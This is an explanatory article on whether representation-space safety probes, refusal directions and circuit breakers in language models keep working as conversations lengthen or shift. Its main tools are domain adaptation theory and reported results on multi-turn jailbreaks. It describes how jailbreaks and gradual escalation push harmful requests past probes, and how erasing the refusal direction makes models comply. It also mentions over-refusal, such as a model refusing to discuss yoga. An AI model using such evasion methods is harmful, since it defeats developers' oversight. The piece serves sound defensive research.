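# Whether safety boundaries in a language model's representation space hold as a conversation changes

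## What a safety boundary in representation space is

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers before it produces a reply, and these lists carry information about what the text means. A safety boundary is a surface in the space of these lists, placed so that harmful cases (such as a request for help with a cyberattack) fall on one side and harmless cases on the other. Developers use these boundaries to flag dangerous requests, to push a model towards refusing them, and to train models that refuse more reliably. The method is already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind runs on these lists in its Gemini models to catch misuse.

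Researchers fit each boundary to a set of examples, which never exactly match the conversations where it is later used. A boundary fitted to single questions may be applied to the fortieth message of a rambling chat about chemistry homework. Researchers have to measure whether it still separates harmful from harmless messages there, and many of their results are discouraging.

### How a conversation becomes activations

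A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector from a lookup table. At this stage the word "shoot" has the same vector in a message about photography as in one about a murder. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. For the vector xᵢ of the i-th token, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two steps (leaving out some normalisation):

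x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x′ᵢ + MLP(x′ᵢ)

The attention step, Attn, computes the relevance of each token up to and including the i-th, then adds a blend of their contents weighted by relevance. The MLP, a small neural network, then reworks the vector without input from other tokens. The vector at a given token and layer is that token's representation, or activation. Llama-3.3-70B, the open model that *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines, has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 numbers.

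In a chat, the software joins the whole history into one token sequence, with markers to show who is speaking. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the activations of old messages stay fixed when a new message arrives, as *Curved Inference* (2025) explains. The activations of the new message depend on everything before it. Only the last token has access to the entire input, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look there for any computation that needs all of it.

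The same sentence therefore starts from the same lookup-table vectors but ends with different activations depending on whether it is the first message or the tenth. The size of the difference varies. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports an experiment that put one harmless exchange on a related topic before each harmful request. The share of requests that set off the method's refusal signal fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%.

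Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three open models under multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a request for harmful output over several conversation turns. Harmful and harmless conversations separated best when the model had the full history, and generally less well when the researchers deleted the earlier turns or combined them into a single message. Part of what marks such a conversation as harmful therefore lies in the earlier turns and reaches the last activation through attention.

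### Fitting a linear boundary

Most safety boundaries are linear. A linear boundary consists of a vector of weights w, one for each number in the activation x, and an offset b. It flags a case if w·x + b is above 0, where w·x means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding up the results. The points where w·x + b equals 0 form a flat surface. The vector w, the safety direction, is perpendicular to that surface, and changing b moves the surface along w.

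The simplest choice of w is the difference of means, w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation of the harmful examples and μ₀ is the average activation of the harmless ones. Setting b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 puts the surface halfway between the two averages, so the rule flags a new case exactly when its activation lies nearer to the harmful average.

Logistic regression instead turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), and adjusts w and b to make the total penalty small. The penalty is −log p for each harmful example and −log(1 − p) for each harmless one, so it is largest for confident mistakes. Unlike the difference of means, logistic regression can give little weight to a number whose average differs between the classes but which varies widely within each class.

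In practice the choice seems to matter little. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, compared the two on detecting violations of written rules such as data-protection law. Logistic regression tied or won at every training size from 2 to 200 pairs of examples, but with ten pairs its average lead was only 0.003 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging the activations over all tokens instead of taking the last one made a much larger difference, lowering the score by 0.099. They also found that searching for the best layer can inflate scores. A random direction, tried at 17 layers and scored at whichever looked best on held-out examples, reached about 0.71 on average, so a probe that scores 0.75 after such a search is only slightly better than a random direction.

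### The single refusal direction and what followed

Arditi and colleagues concluded that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. They studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token after the instruction, and kept the vector that worked best on separate examples. Erasing that direction from all activations made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

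Later researchers accepted the experimental results but found the conclusion too simple. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation rather than averaging. They found several directions that act independently, as well as cones, which are multidimensional regions in which every direction controls refusal.

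Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The typical cosine similarity between them was only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Yet pushing activations along any of the 11 raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion, and the choice of direction mostly affected how the refusal was worded. The single direction is therefore fairly good for controlling refusal, although it describes what the model encodes rather poorly.

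*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made the more important correction for boundaries. Activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and by whether the model refuses at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens. To check that harmfulness and refusal are distinct, Zhao and colleagues appended to harmless instructions a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at no. They also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal large.

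*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, reports that jailbreaks moved harmful inputs towards the safe side of a probe across seven attack methods and five models. This seems to contradict the first finding, but both can be true because the first concerns only some jailbreaks and one token position. A claim about a safety boundary is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies what the boundary separates and at which token.

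### Reading, steering and training

The least intrusive way to use a boundary is to read it with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. A high score from the probe triggers an alarm or a block. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it uses over 10,000 times less compute than a language model acting as a classifier.

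Steering changes the activations as the model runs, typically by adding a multiple of the safety direction, x + αw. For this to work, w must cause the behaviour when added, as well as separate the two classes.

The remaining use is training, in which the developer changes the model's weights to separate its representations of the two classes, often without specifying w or b. One example is circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that its activations on harmful material point away from their original direction. Another is *HARC* (2026), a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness direction to the refusal direction. If the separation fails in a new conversation, the model answers the harmful request, and nothing detects the failure unless the developer has added a separate monitor.

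### The transfer assumption

All these uses rest on a transfer assumption. The source distribution, S, is the labelled conversations used to fit the boundary, and the target distribution, T, is the conversations the boundary is later applied to. ε_S(w, b) is the probability that a case drawn from S falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and ε_T(w, b) is the same probability under T. Fitting makes ε_S small. The transfer assumption is that ε_T is about as small *for the same w and b*, with activations read at the same layer and token position. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, point out a closely related assumption in interpretability research, that a feature keeps its meaning throughout a text.

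The assumption does not require activations to stay put. If a longer history adds a vector v to an activation, the score changes by w·v, which is zero when v runs parallel to the surface. Nor is it enough that harmful and harmless cases remain separable in the new setting. Husieva and Alvarez found that separability increased towards the later turns of an attack, most of all along a direction fitted to final turns. That is no comfort to someone whose boundary came from single prompts and points elsewhere. (Domain adaptation theory turns these considerations into a bound on ε_T.)

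A context shift is any difference between the conversations in S and those in T. The kinds that recur in the literature are these:

- More turns. The request comes after earlier exchanges, and its harmfulness may depend on them, so the correct label can change along with the activation.
- Longer text. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not carry over to long ones.
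- A new role or topic. The model may be playing a character, or the subject may be one that the training examples never touched.
- A new attack style. Husieva and Alvarez fitted directions to three automated attack methods, and each direction generally separated best on the method it came from.
- A new data source. Real users do not write like the people, or the models, who compose benchmark prompts.

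Several usually arrive together, which makes it hard to say afterwards which one did the damage.

### Measuring success

The AUC, which many papers call the AUROC, is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the boundary flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Changing b can change both rates but not the AUC.

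Two further measures describe what the model does. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful output. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, which Joad and colleagues report as the share of harmless prompts refused. If a probe blocks everything it flags, each false positive affects the user in the same way as an over-refusal.

An attack that evades a probe may still produce nothing useful, so the attack success rate can't be calculated by subtracting the detection rate from 100%. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) hand-checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm.

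### Ranking failure and threshold failure

Suppose a boundary gives five harmless training cases the scores −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, and five harmful ones the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The threshold is 0, so every case is on the correct side. Now suppose the context changes these scores in different ways.

| Context | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUC | False positives | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
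| As in training | −5 to −1 | 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
| All scores fall by 4 | −9 to −5 | −3 to 1 | 1.0 | 0% | 20% |
| All scores rise by 4 | −1 to 3 | 5 to 9 | 1.0 | 60% | 100% |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 6 | −5 to −1 | −5 to −1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the ranking is still perfect, but the boundary misses four out of five harmful cases. Moving the threshold to −4 fixes this completely. In the last row, no threshold helps because the direction no longer separates the classes. The second row shows a threshold failure, and the last row shows a ranking failure.

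The distinction is less clear when traffic mixes contexts. If half the traffic looks like the first row and half like the second, the ranking within each half is perfect, but no single threshold is right for both, and the AUC over all the traffic is 0.955.

Real detectors fail in both ways. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four open models and twelve families of jailbreak. They set each detector's threshold so that 95% of a sample of harmless prompts scored below it, which should give a false positive rate of 5%. When that sample came from a curated instruction set, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users.

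Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts fixed most of that problem but revealed the opposite one, missed attacks. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for one attack family but caught only 11.4% of its attacks, because their scores were bunched just under the threshold. Letting the false positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% raised detection to 100%. A linear probe on Llama-3 caught none of the attacks in the same family because it barely separated them from benign prompts (AUC 0.586).

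In other studies, the threshold has often transferred less well than the direction. Sadhu and colleagues moved directions between 20 regulatory domains, and the AUC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. A threshold set for 5% false positives gave a median of 7% in the new domain, but 26% to 31% in the worst twentieth of cases. However, those domains resemble one another. When the researchers held out a whole family of data, either all the compliance sets or all the general safety sets, the AUC fell to about chance. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that when classifiers of malicious prompts were tested on datasets they hadn't been trained on, the best cut-off on the predicted probability was 0.01 rather than the usual 0.5.

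Resetting a threshold requires only harmless examples from the new setting, but there must be enough of them. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, a threshold meant to give 10% false positives gave 18.67% on test data. Another benchmark had only 23 independent harmless cases, which was too few to set a threshold. If the threshold is the highest of n harmless scores, 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 5% requires 0.95ⁿ < 0.05, so n must be at least 59.

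More harmless data cannot correct a probe's failure to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test of harmful against harmless prompts, but 0.701 to 0.860 on closely matched ones. Choosing new thresholds from labelled matched pairs still left error rates of 0.229 to 0.329.

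## What domain adaptation bounds say about a boundary in new conversations

Theorists were studying the transfer assumption well before large language models existed, in a field called domain adaptation. They study when a classifier trained on one distribution will work on another for which labels are scarce or missing. A typical example is a spam filter trained on some people's email and then given to a new user. For safety boundaries, the setup in *When Benchmarks Lie* fits this theory well. It uses 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts, about 105,000 prompts in total, and holds out each dataset in turn. The source distribution S is the 17 datasets used for training, and the target distribution T is the one held out.

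The field's best-known result is an upper limit on the target error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that any classifier h of a chosen kind satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here h is a boundary, given by a choice of w and b. The chosen kind of boundary might be all linear boundaries at one layer and token position. As before, ε_S(h) is the source error and ε_T(h) is the target error, while d is the discrepancy and λ is the joint error.

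### The terms and the proof

To define the discrepancy, take any two boundaries h and h′ and find the share of cases on which they disagree, once under S and once under T. The discrepancy is twice the largest gap between these shares that any pair of boundaries can produce:

d(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

So ½d lies between 0 and 1. Labels play no part in it, which means that a developer can study it using raw conversations that nobody has marked as harmful or harmless. (Ben-David and colleagues call this quantity the HΔH-divergence. The name "discrepancy" comes from Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), who extended the idea in *Domain Adaptation* from counting mistakes to other measures of loss.)

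The joint error does depend on labels. It is the lowest total error that any single boundary can reach over the two distributions:

λ = min over h of [ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ]

We write h* for the boundary of the chosen kind that reaches this minimum. A small λ means that h* works in both settings, but training on source data may not find h*.

The proof has three steps. Let ε_T(h, h*) be the share of target cases on which h and h* disagree, and let ε_S(h, h*) be the same share under S.

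1. If h is wrong on a target case, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. By the definition of d, moving from T to S changes the share of disagreements by at most ½d. So ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½d.
3. If h and h* disagree on a source case, one of them is wrong. So ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Putting these together gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs are, so it applies to activations as well as to email. Later bounds measure distance differently, but according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), they have the same three parts: a source error, a divergence between the unlabelled distributions, and a term for the difficulty of adaptation, which nobody can estimate from the available data.

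### Estimating the discrepancy

Nobody can try every pair of boundaries, but we can estimate d by training a classifier to tell source activations from target activations, using equal numbers of each. If this domain classifier labels every activation in some region A "target" and all others "source", its error is err = ½[P_S(A) + 1 − P_T(A)], so 1 − 2·err = P_T(A) − P_S(A). This is the gap in the definition of d, with A as the region where two boundaries disagree. The best domain classifier therefore gives ½d = 1 − 2·err. An error of 50%, equivalent to guessing, means d is 0, and an error of 0 means d is at its maximum of 2.

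Two problems push the estimate of d down. The region where two linear boundaries disagree is a pair of opposite wedges, but a linear domain classifier can only pick out everything on one side of a flat surface. Finding the best linear classifier is also computationally hard in general, so the trained one may fall short of it. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a valid bound needs an upper limit on d, whereas this procedure gives a lower one.

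The estimated distance still seems to be a decent guide to which source is closer, though it doesn't seem to predict the size of the error well. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a part-of-speech tagger on financial news and applied it to biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the estimated distance was 1.796 out of a possible 2, which means a classifier separating the two kinds of text erred about 5% of the time, and the tagger got 25.3% of the biomedical tags wrong. A representation built to bring the two kinds of text together cut the distance to 0.211, but the tagging error fell only to 21.6%. In the 2010 paper, which used Amazon reviews, training on more distant product categories led to higher error on clothing reviews.

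### Two boundaries that source data cannot tell apart

To see how the terms behave, suppose each activation has two coordinates, harmful wording and harmful purpose, each either 0 or 1. In training, harmful requests are always (1, 1) and harmless ones always (0, 0), in equal numbers. In the target, wording and purpose agree in only 60% of cases, and purpose determines the label. A novelist's question about how detectives catch a poisoner is at (1, 0), and a blandly worded question from a poisoner is at (0, 1).

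| Wording, purpose | Share of S | Share of T | Label in T | Boundary on wording | Boundary on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 30% | harmless | right | right |
| 1, 1 | 50% | 30% | harmful | right | right |
| 1, 0 | 0% | 20% | harmless | wrong | right |
| 0, 1 | 0% | 20% | harmful | wrong | right |

A boundary on wording and a boundary on purpose both have zero source error, but their target errors are 0.4 and 0 respectively. The joint error is 0 because the purpose boundary is right everywhere. The two boundaries never disagree on S and disagree on 40% of T, so ½d is at least 0.4. It can't be larger, because only 40% of the cases moved between S and T. The bound for both boundaries is 0 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, which equals the wording boundary's target error but overstates the purpose boundary's by 0.4.

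More source data would not help choose between them, because every source example fits both. The boundary a developer gets depends on the fitting method. The difference of means gives w = (1, 1) and b = −1, which flags only requests with both harmful wording and harmful purpose. It misses the disguised 20%, so its target error is 0.2. The same requests and labels can give a different boundary if the wording coordinate runs from 0 to 3, perhaps because the model represents vocabulary more strongly than intent. The difference of means is then (3, 1), the fitted boundary agrees with the wording boundary on all four kinds of request, and the target error rises to 0.4.

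The example also shows that the linear estimate of the discrepancy can be too low. The ideal domain classifier would label a case "target" whenever wording and purpose differ, but no straight line separates those two corners of the square from the other two. The best straight line cuts off only one corner, which gives an estimate of 0.2 for ½d when the true value is 0.4. Putting 0.2 into the formula would then give a supposed upper limit of 0.2 on the error rate of a wording boundary whose actual error rate is 0.4.

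Something similar happens with real data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) had reported directions in activations that separate true statements from false ones and carry over to new datasets, including negated statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with classifiers that see only the surface form of the text. One such classifier, trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about cities, had an accuracy of 0.35, below the 0.50 expected from guessing, because the cues it had learned tended to predict the wrong label in the new data. A probe can still transfer when surface cues fail. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the surface classifier scored 0.49 and the published probes on two larger models each scored 0.97, so those probes had found something closer to purpose than to wording, in the terms of the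 example.

### The same activations with the labels reversed

Now suppose the new target keeps the training distribution of activations and changes only the labels. Half the activations are again (1, 1) and half are (0, 0), but the (1, 1) cases are harmless and the (0, 0) cases are harmful. S and T contain the same activations in the same proportions, so a domain classifier can do no better than chance at telling S from T. Every pair of boundaries also disagrees equally often on both, so the discrepancy is 0.

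Yet any boundary that is right about an activation in one setting is wrong about it in the other. Every boundary's source and target errors therefore sum to 1, so the joint error is 1. A boundary with zero source error gets every target case wrong, and the bound on its target error is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. The bound holds but is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out, because no error rate can exceed 1.

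Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that an attempt to improve transfer can create this situation. In their example, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the target inputs between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 from −½ to 3/2 and 0 elsewhere, so a single interval classifies both perfectly. Now add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets fill the range from 0 to 1, and the discrepancy vanishes. But the upper half of the range has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, and the reverse holds for the lower half. The alignment has raised the joint error from 0 to 1. (They also prove a lower bound on the joint error of methods that align representations in this way.)

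In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that someone could construct a target domain where a good source classifier fails completely, but they believed that this does not happen in realistic problems with a rich enough class of classifiers. That is reasonable for product reviews, since "waste of money" is negative whether the product is a book or a toaster. It is harder to assume for activations in the middle of a conversation, where Lampinen and colleagues have measured reversals along factuality and ethics directions.

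Some analyses of safety boundaries assume that the correct label stays the same. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), for instance, studies the error of a linear safety readout when someone rewords a prompt without changing its safety label. This assumption is reasonable for a single reworded request, but less reasonable for a longer conversation, where the history can change the correct label. Even a change that preserves the label can move a harmful request to a region of representation space where the training data had only harmless requests.

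### What unlabelled conversations cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, an algorithm can't escape these problems by studying unlabelled target conversations before choosing a boundary. Neither a small joint error nor a small discrepancy is enough on its own to guarantee a low error on the target. For each case, the paper constructs two possible targets with the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data, so the algorithm can't tell them apart. Any boundary that does well on one target does badly on the other. For any algorithm, there is a target on which it has at least a 50% chance of an error of ½ or more.

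The two-coordinate example can be paired with a second target of this kind, which has the same activations but is labeled by wording instead of purpose. The two targets give opposite labels to 40% of cases, so any boundary's errors on them must add up to at least 0.4. The difference-of-means boundary has an error of 0.2 on each, and no boundary can have a lower worst-case error across the two. Doing better requires labels from the target or some outside reason to believe that purpose determines the label.

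Many domain adaptation methods assume covariate shift, which means that an identical input has the same chance of being harmful in both settings. This excludes the exact reversal above, but the joint error can still be high. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues place source cases on a line at odd multiples of a tiny number and target cases at even multiples, then give all the source cases one label and all the target cases the other. The assumption holds automatically because no input appears in both sets. A threshold on the line can hardly tell the two sets apart, yet the joint error is close to 1. Activations with thousands of coordinates will almost never repeat exactly, so the assumption excludes very little for a safety boundary.

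They also examined reweighting, which gives more weight to the source examples that most resemble the target. In one of their constructions, ordinary training gets every target case wrong and reweighting gets nearly all of them right. When they flipped the target labels, ordinary training got every case right and reweighting got nearly all of them wrong, although the discrepancy was unchanged and the joint error stayed small. A developer who gives extra weight to training prompts that resemble current traffic therefore can't tell from unlabelled traffic whether this helps or hurts.

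A more cautious approach is to use an algorithm that can reject a classifier. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) develops procedures that take a trained classifier and unlabelled target data, then either accept the classifier with a guarantee about its target error or reject it without one. The paper gives the first proof that the ordinary discrepancy is hard to compute in general, so its tests use a localised discrepancy, which compares the trained classifier with a chosen set of alternatives instead of comparing all possible pairs of classifiers. This makes the test efficient for several kinds of classifier.

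When no classifier of the chosen kind is perfect in both settings, however, the guarantee still depends on the joint error. The test must also accept, with high probability, when the unlabelled source and target distributions are the same. They are the same in the reversed-label case, so the test would accept a boundary that is wrong every time. This does not violate the guarantee, which is uninformative when the joint error is 1.

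### A limit, and usually a loose one

A large bound is only weak evidence that a boundary will fail. Suppose a longer history adds the same large vector, parallel to the boundary, to every activation. A domain classifier can then separate long conversations from short ones perfectly, so ½d is 1 and the bound is vacuous, but the boundary makes exactly the same mistakes as before. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that bounds of this type are vacuous whenever the chosen kind of classifier can separate source from target perfectly. A linear classifier will often be able to do this when activations have thousands of coordinates.

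Finite samples make matters worse. The full theorem of Ben-David and colleagues includes another term, to cover the risk that m unlabelled cases from each distribution are unrepresentative:

4 · √( (2D·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and D is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the chosen kind of classifier is. For linear boundaries, D is the number of coordinates plus one. With the 8,192 coordinates of Llama-3.3-70B, a million conversations from each side, and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 1.95. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 550 million conversations from each side.

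The same problem occurs in small experiments. For two of the product categories in the Amazon study, the distance term alone was well above ½, and Ben-David and colleagues warned against reading their curves as numerical estimates of the true error. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found them all vacuous. Much of the looseness came from the sample-size terms, especially where they interacted with the measures of shift. Newer techniques tightened the bounds considerably.

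Rosenfeld and Garg get more useful numbers by bounding the target error of one trained classifier at a time. They search for a critic, a second classifier that agrees with the first on source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on target data. The bound is the first classifier's source error, plus the critic's disagreement with it on target data, minus their disagreement on source data, plus a sampling term that does not grow with the number of coordinates. With 1,000 source cases, 1,000 target cases and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 0.09. Across many image benchmarks, the bound held almost every time, even where accuracy had dropped by as much as 70%.

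It relies on the assumption, though, that the true labels disagree with the trained classifier no more than the critic does. In the two-coordinate example, it again gives 0.4 for both boundaries, because each boundary serves as the critic for the other. The tighter calculation therefore still doesn't show whether wording or purpose determines harm.

The joint error remains the main obstacle. In the review experiments, Ben-David and colleagues treated it as negligible because some words are positive or negative whatever the product. They acknowledged that estimating it would require labelled target data, and that anyone with enough of that data would not need to adapt a source classifier. Their theory also gives a number of labelled target examples beyond which source data would only do harm, even in unlimited supply. With values chosen to resemble the review data, that number was about 3,130.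 A safety team that can label a few hundred conversations from the new setting can count the boundary's mistakes on them directly.

### A target chosen by an attacker

Unlike a new customer whose email happens to be unusual, an attacker chooses the target distribution after the developer has fixed the boundary. The inequality still holds for that distribution, but estimating its terms requires samples from it, and the developer has none for a new attack style until the attacks begin.

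In the two-coordinate example, an attacker facing the wording boundary would send only harmful requests in harmless wording. The target error would rise from 0.4 to 1. The joint error would still be 0, because the purpose boundary would catch all of these requests, but ½d would be 1, and so would the bound. If the developer had fitted the purpose boundary instead, the same attack would fail, yet the bound would still be 1. If a boundary misses even one harmful request, its error is 1 on a target made up of that request repeated. This can happen even if the boundary's average error is low on any test set. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could in principle exploit a probe's reliance on shortcuts.

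Average error can also stay low when the boundary misses every attack, if attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, missing them all raises the error over all traffic by at most 0.0001. It also raises ½d by at most 0.0001, a change too small for any realistic domain classifier to detect. A useful guarantee would have to treat the attacks as a separate distribution.

The critic method has a subtler problem with attackers. Rosenfeld and Garg defend their assumption partly on the grounds that nobody chose the true labels in response to the trained classifier. An attacker doesn't choose the labels either, but does choose cases that the boundary is likely to misclassify. If the resulting activations are well separated from the training data, a linear critic may still reveal the danger. But if they lie among the activations of harmless requests, every linear critic that fits the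 source data may also classify them as harmless, in which case the computed bound will be too low.

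## Circuit breakers in gradually escalating conversations

Circuit breaking is a good test of the transfer assumption because its inventors expected it to work against attacks they had never seen. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that attacks vary endlessly but must all lead the model into the internal states from which it writes harmful text, so a developer who disrupts those states would not need to anticipate the attacks. This works only if harmful text has similar activations regardless of the conversation that led to it. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that the activations can change a great deal. Their probes usually marked less of the same harmful response as harmful when the model was given more of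 the preceding conversation.

### The two losses

Circuit breaking trains one copy of a model while keeping another frozen, and it uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and replies, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored model. The retain set contains text that the model should handle as it did before training: ordinary instructional conversations, a test set for exaggerated refusal and, for Llama-3, extra examples of refusals.

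For a token of harmful text, let u be the frozen model's activation and v the trained model's activation at the same layer. The rerouting loss is

L_reroute = ReLU(cos(u, v)), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. At the start v equals u, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. Suppose u is (3, 4). If training moves v to (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so the loss has hardly changed. At (4, −3) the two vectors are perpendicular and the loss is 0. The loss is also 0 at (−4, 3), and at (−3, −4), where the cosine is −1. The loss therefore pushes v away from its original direction without specifying a new one, which may be why a model with circuit breakers sometimes produces gibberish instead of a polite refusal.

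The retain loss is the distance between the two models' activations on harmless text:

L_retain = ‖u − v‖

At step t of T, training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

For the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. The weights started at 10 for rerouting and 0 for retention, and ended at 5 each. They applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and the procedure took 20 minutes on one GPU.

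The safety boundary is implicit, since neither loss contains a w or a b. It runs between the activations that the trained model reroutes and those it leaves in place. Both losses depend only on the training text, so they do not directly determine where the boundary lies for a harmful reply at the end of a long conversation. If that reply's activations resemble those of the retain set, the retain loss even favours leaving them unchanged.

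### Results on single-turn attacks

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, which they submitted both unaltered and through nine kinds of attack. Circuit breaking cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the most effective of the nine attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time. On a Mistral model, the average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Llama-3's average score on a set of general ability tests fell slightly, from 68.8 to 68.3. Llama-3 also refused more of 500 harmless requests from real users, 6.2% compared with 2.2% before, though Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

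They also compared circuit breaking with probes trained on the same data, which stopped the reply as soon as any token scored above a threshold. With the threshold set to give the same over-refusal rate as circuit breaking, a linear probe reduced average attack success on Llama-3 across five test conditions from 32.6% to 9.0%, and a small neural network reduced it to 6.8%. Circuit breaking, which changes the model itself, reduced it to 3.1%, but the simpler probes achieved most of that reduction.

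To check the mechanism, Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful reply and compared the two models' activations on it. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity between the activations dropped sharply before the model had generated any text, so on that example, at least, training had the effect the loss was designed to produce.

There were early signs that circuit breakers had limits. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) found that the original tests had overestimated the method's resistance to attacks on the model's input vectors. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection against the others depended largely on how close they were to the training category, much as a theory based on discrepancy would predict. They also restricted their main claim to single-turn conversations. The method remains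 a standard point of comparison, and *BarrierSteer* (2026), which proposes a steering method, uses it as a baseline.

### Success rates over several turns

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large multi-turn test, in which experienced testers used a chat window to attack a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by circuit breakers. They obtained harmful output for 51.7% of 240 HarmBench requests, while at least one of six automated single-turn attacks succeeded on 8.3%. But up to three testers could try each request, for up to 30 minutes each, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra turns from that of human persistence and ingenuity.

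Bullwinkel and colleagues used an automated version of Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak that begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. They chose ten harmful objectives and planned 20 attempts at each, against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without circuit breakers. Each attempt allowed up to ten turns and ten retries, and a language model judged the outcome against written criteria. The attack succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original model and 54.2% on the one with circuit breakers.

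Attacks on the protected model succeeded between 7.1% and 94.4% of the time, depending on the objective. A rate of 7.1% is impossible with 20 attempts (it matches one success in 14), so the counts must leave out some attempts. Even with all 200 attempts per model, the margin of error on the difference between the two overall rates would be about ten percentage points either way, as large as the difference itself. But the rate was lower with circuit breakers for nine of the ten objectives, so they probably helped a little.

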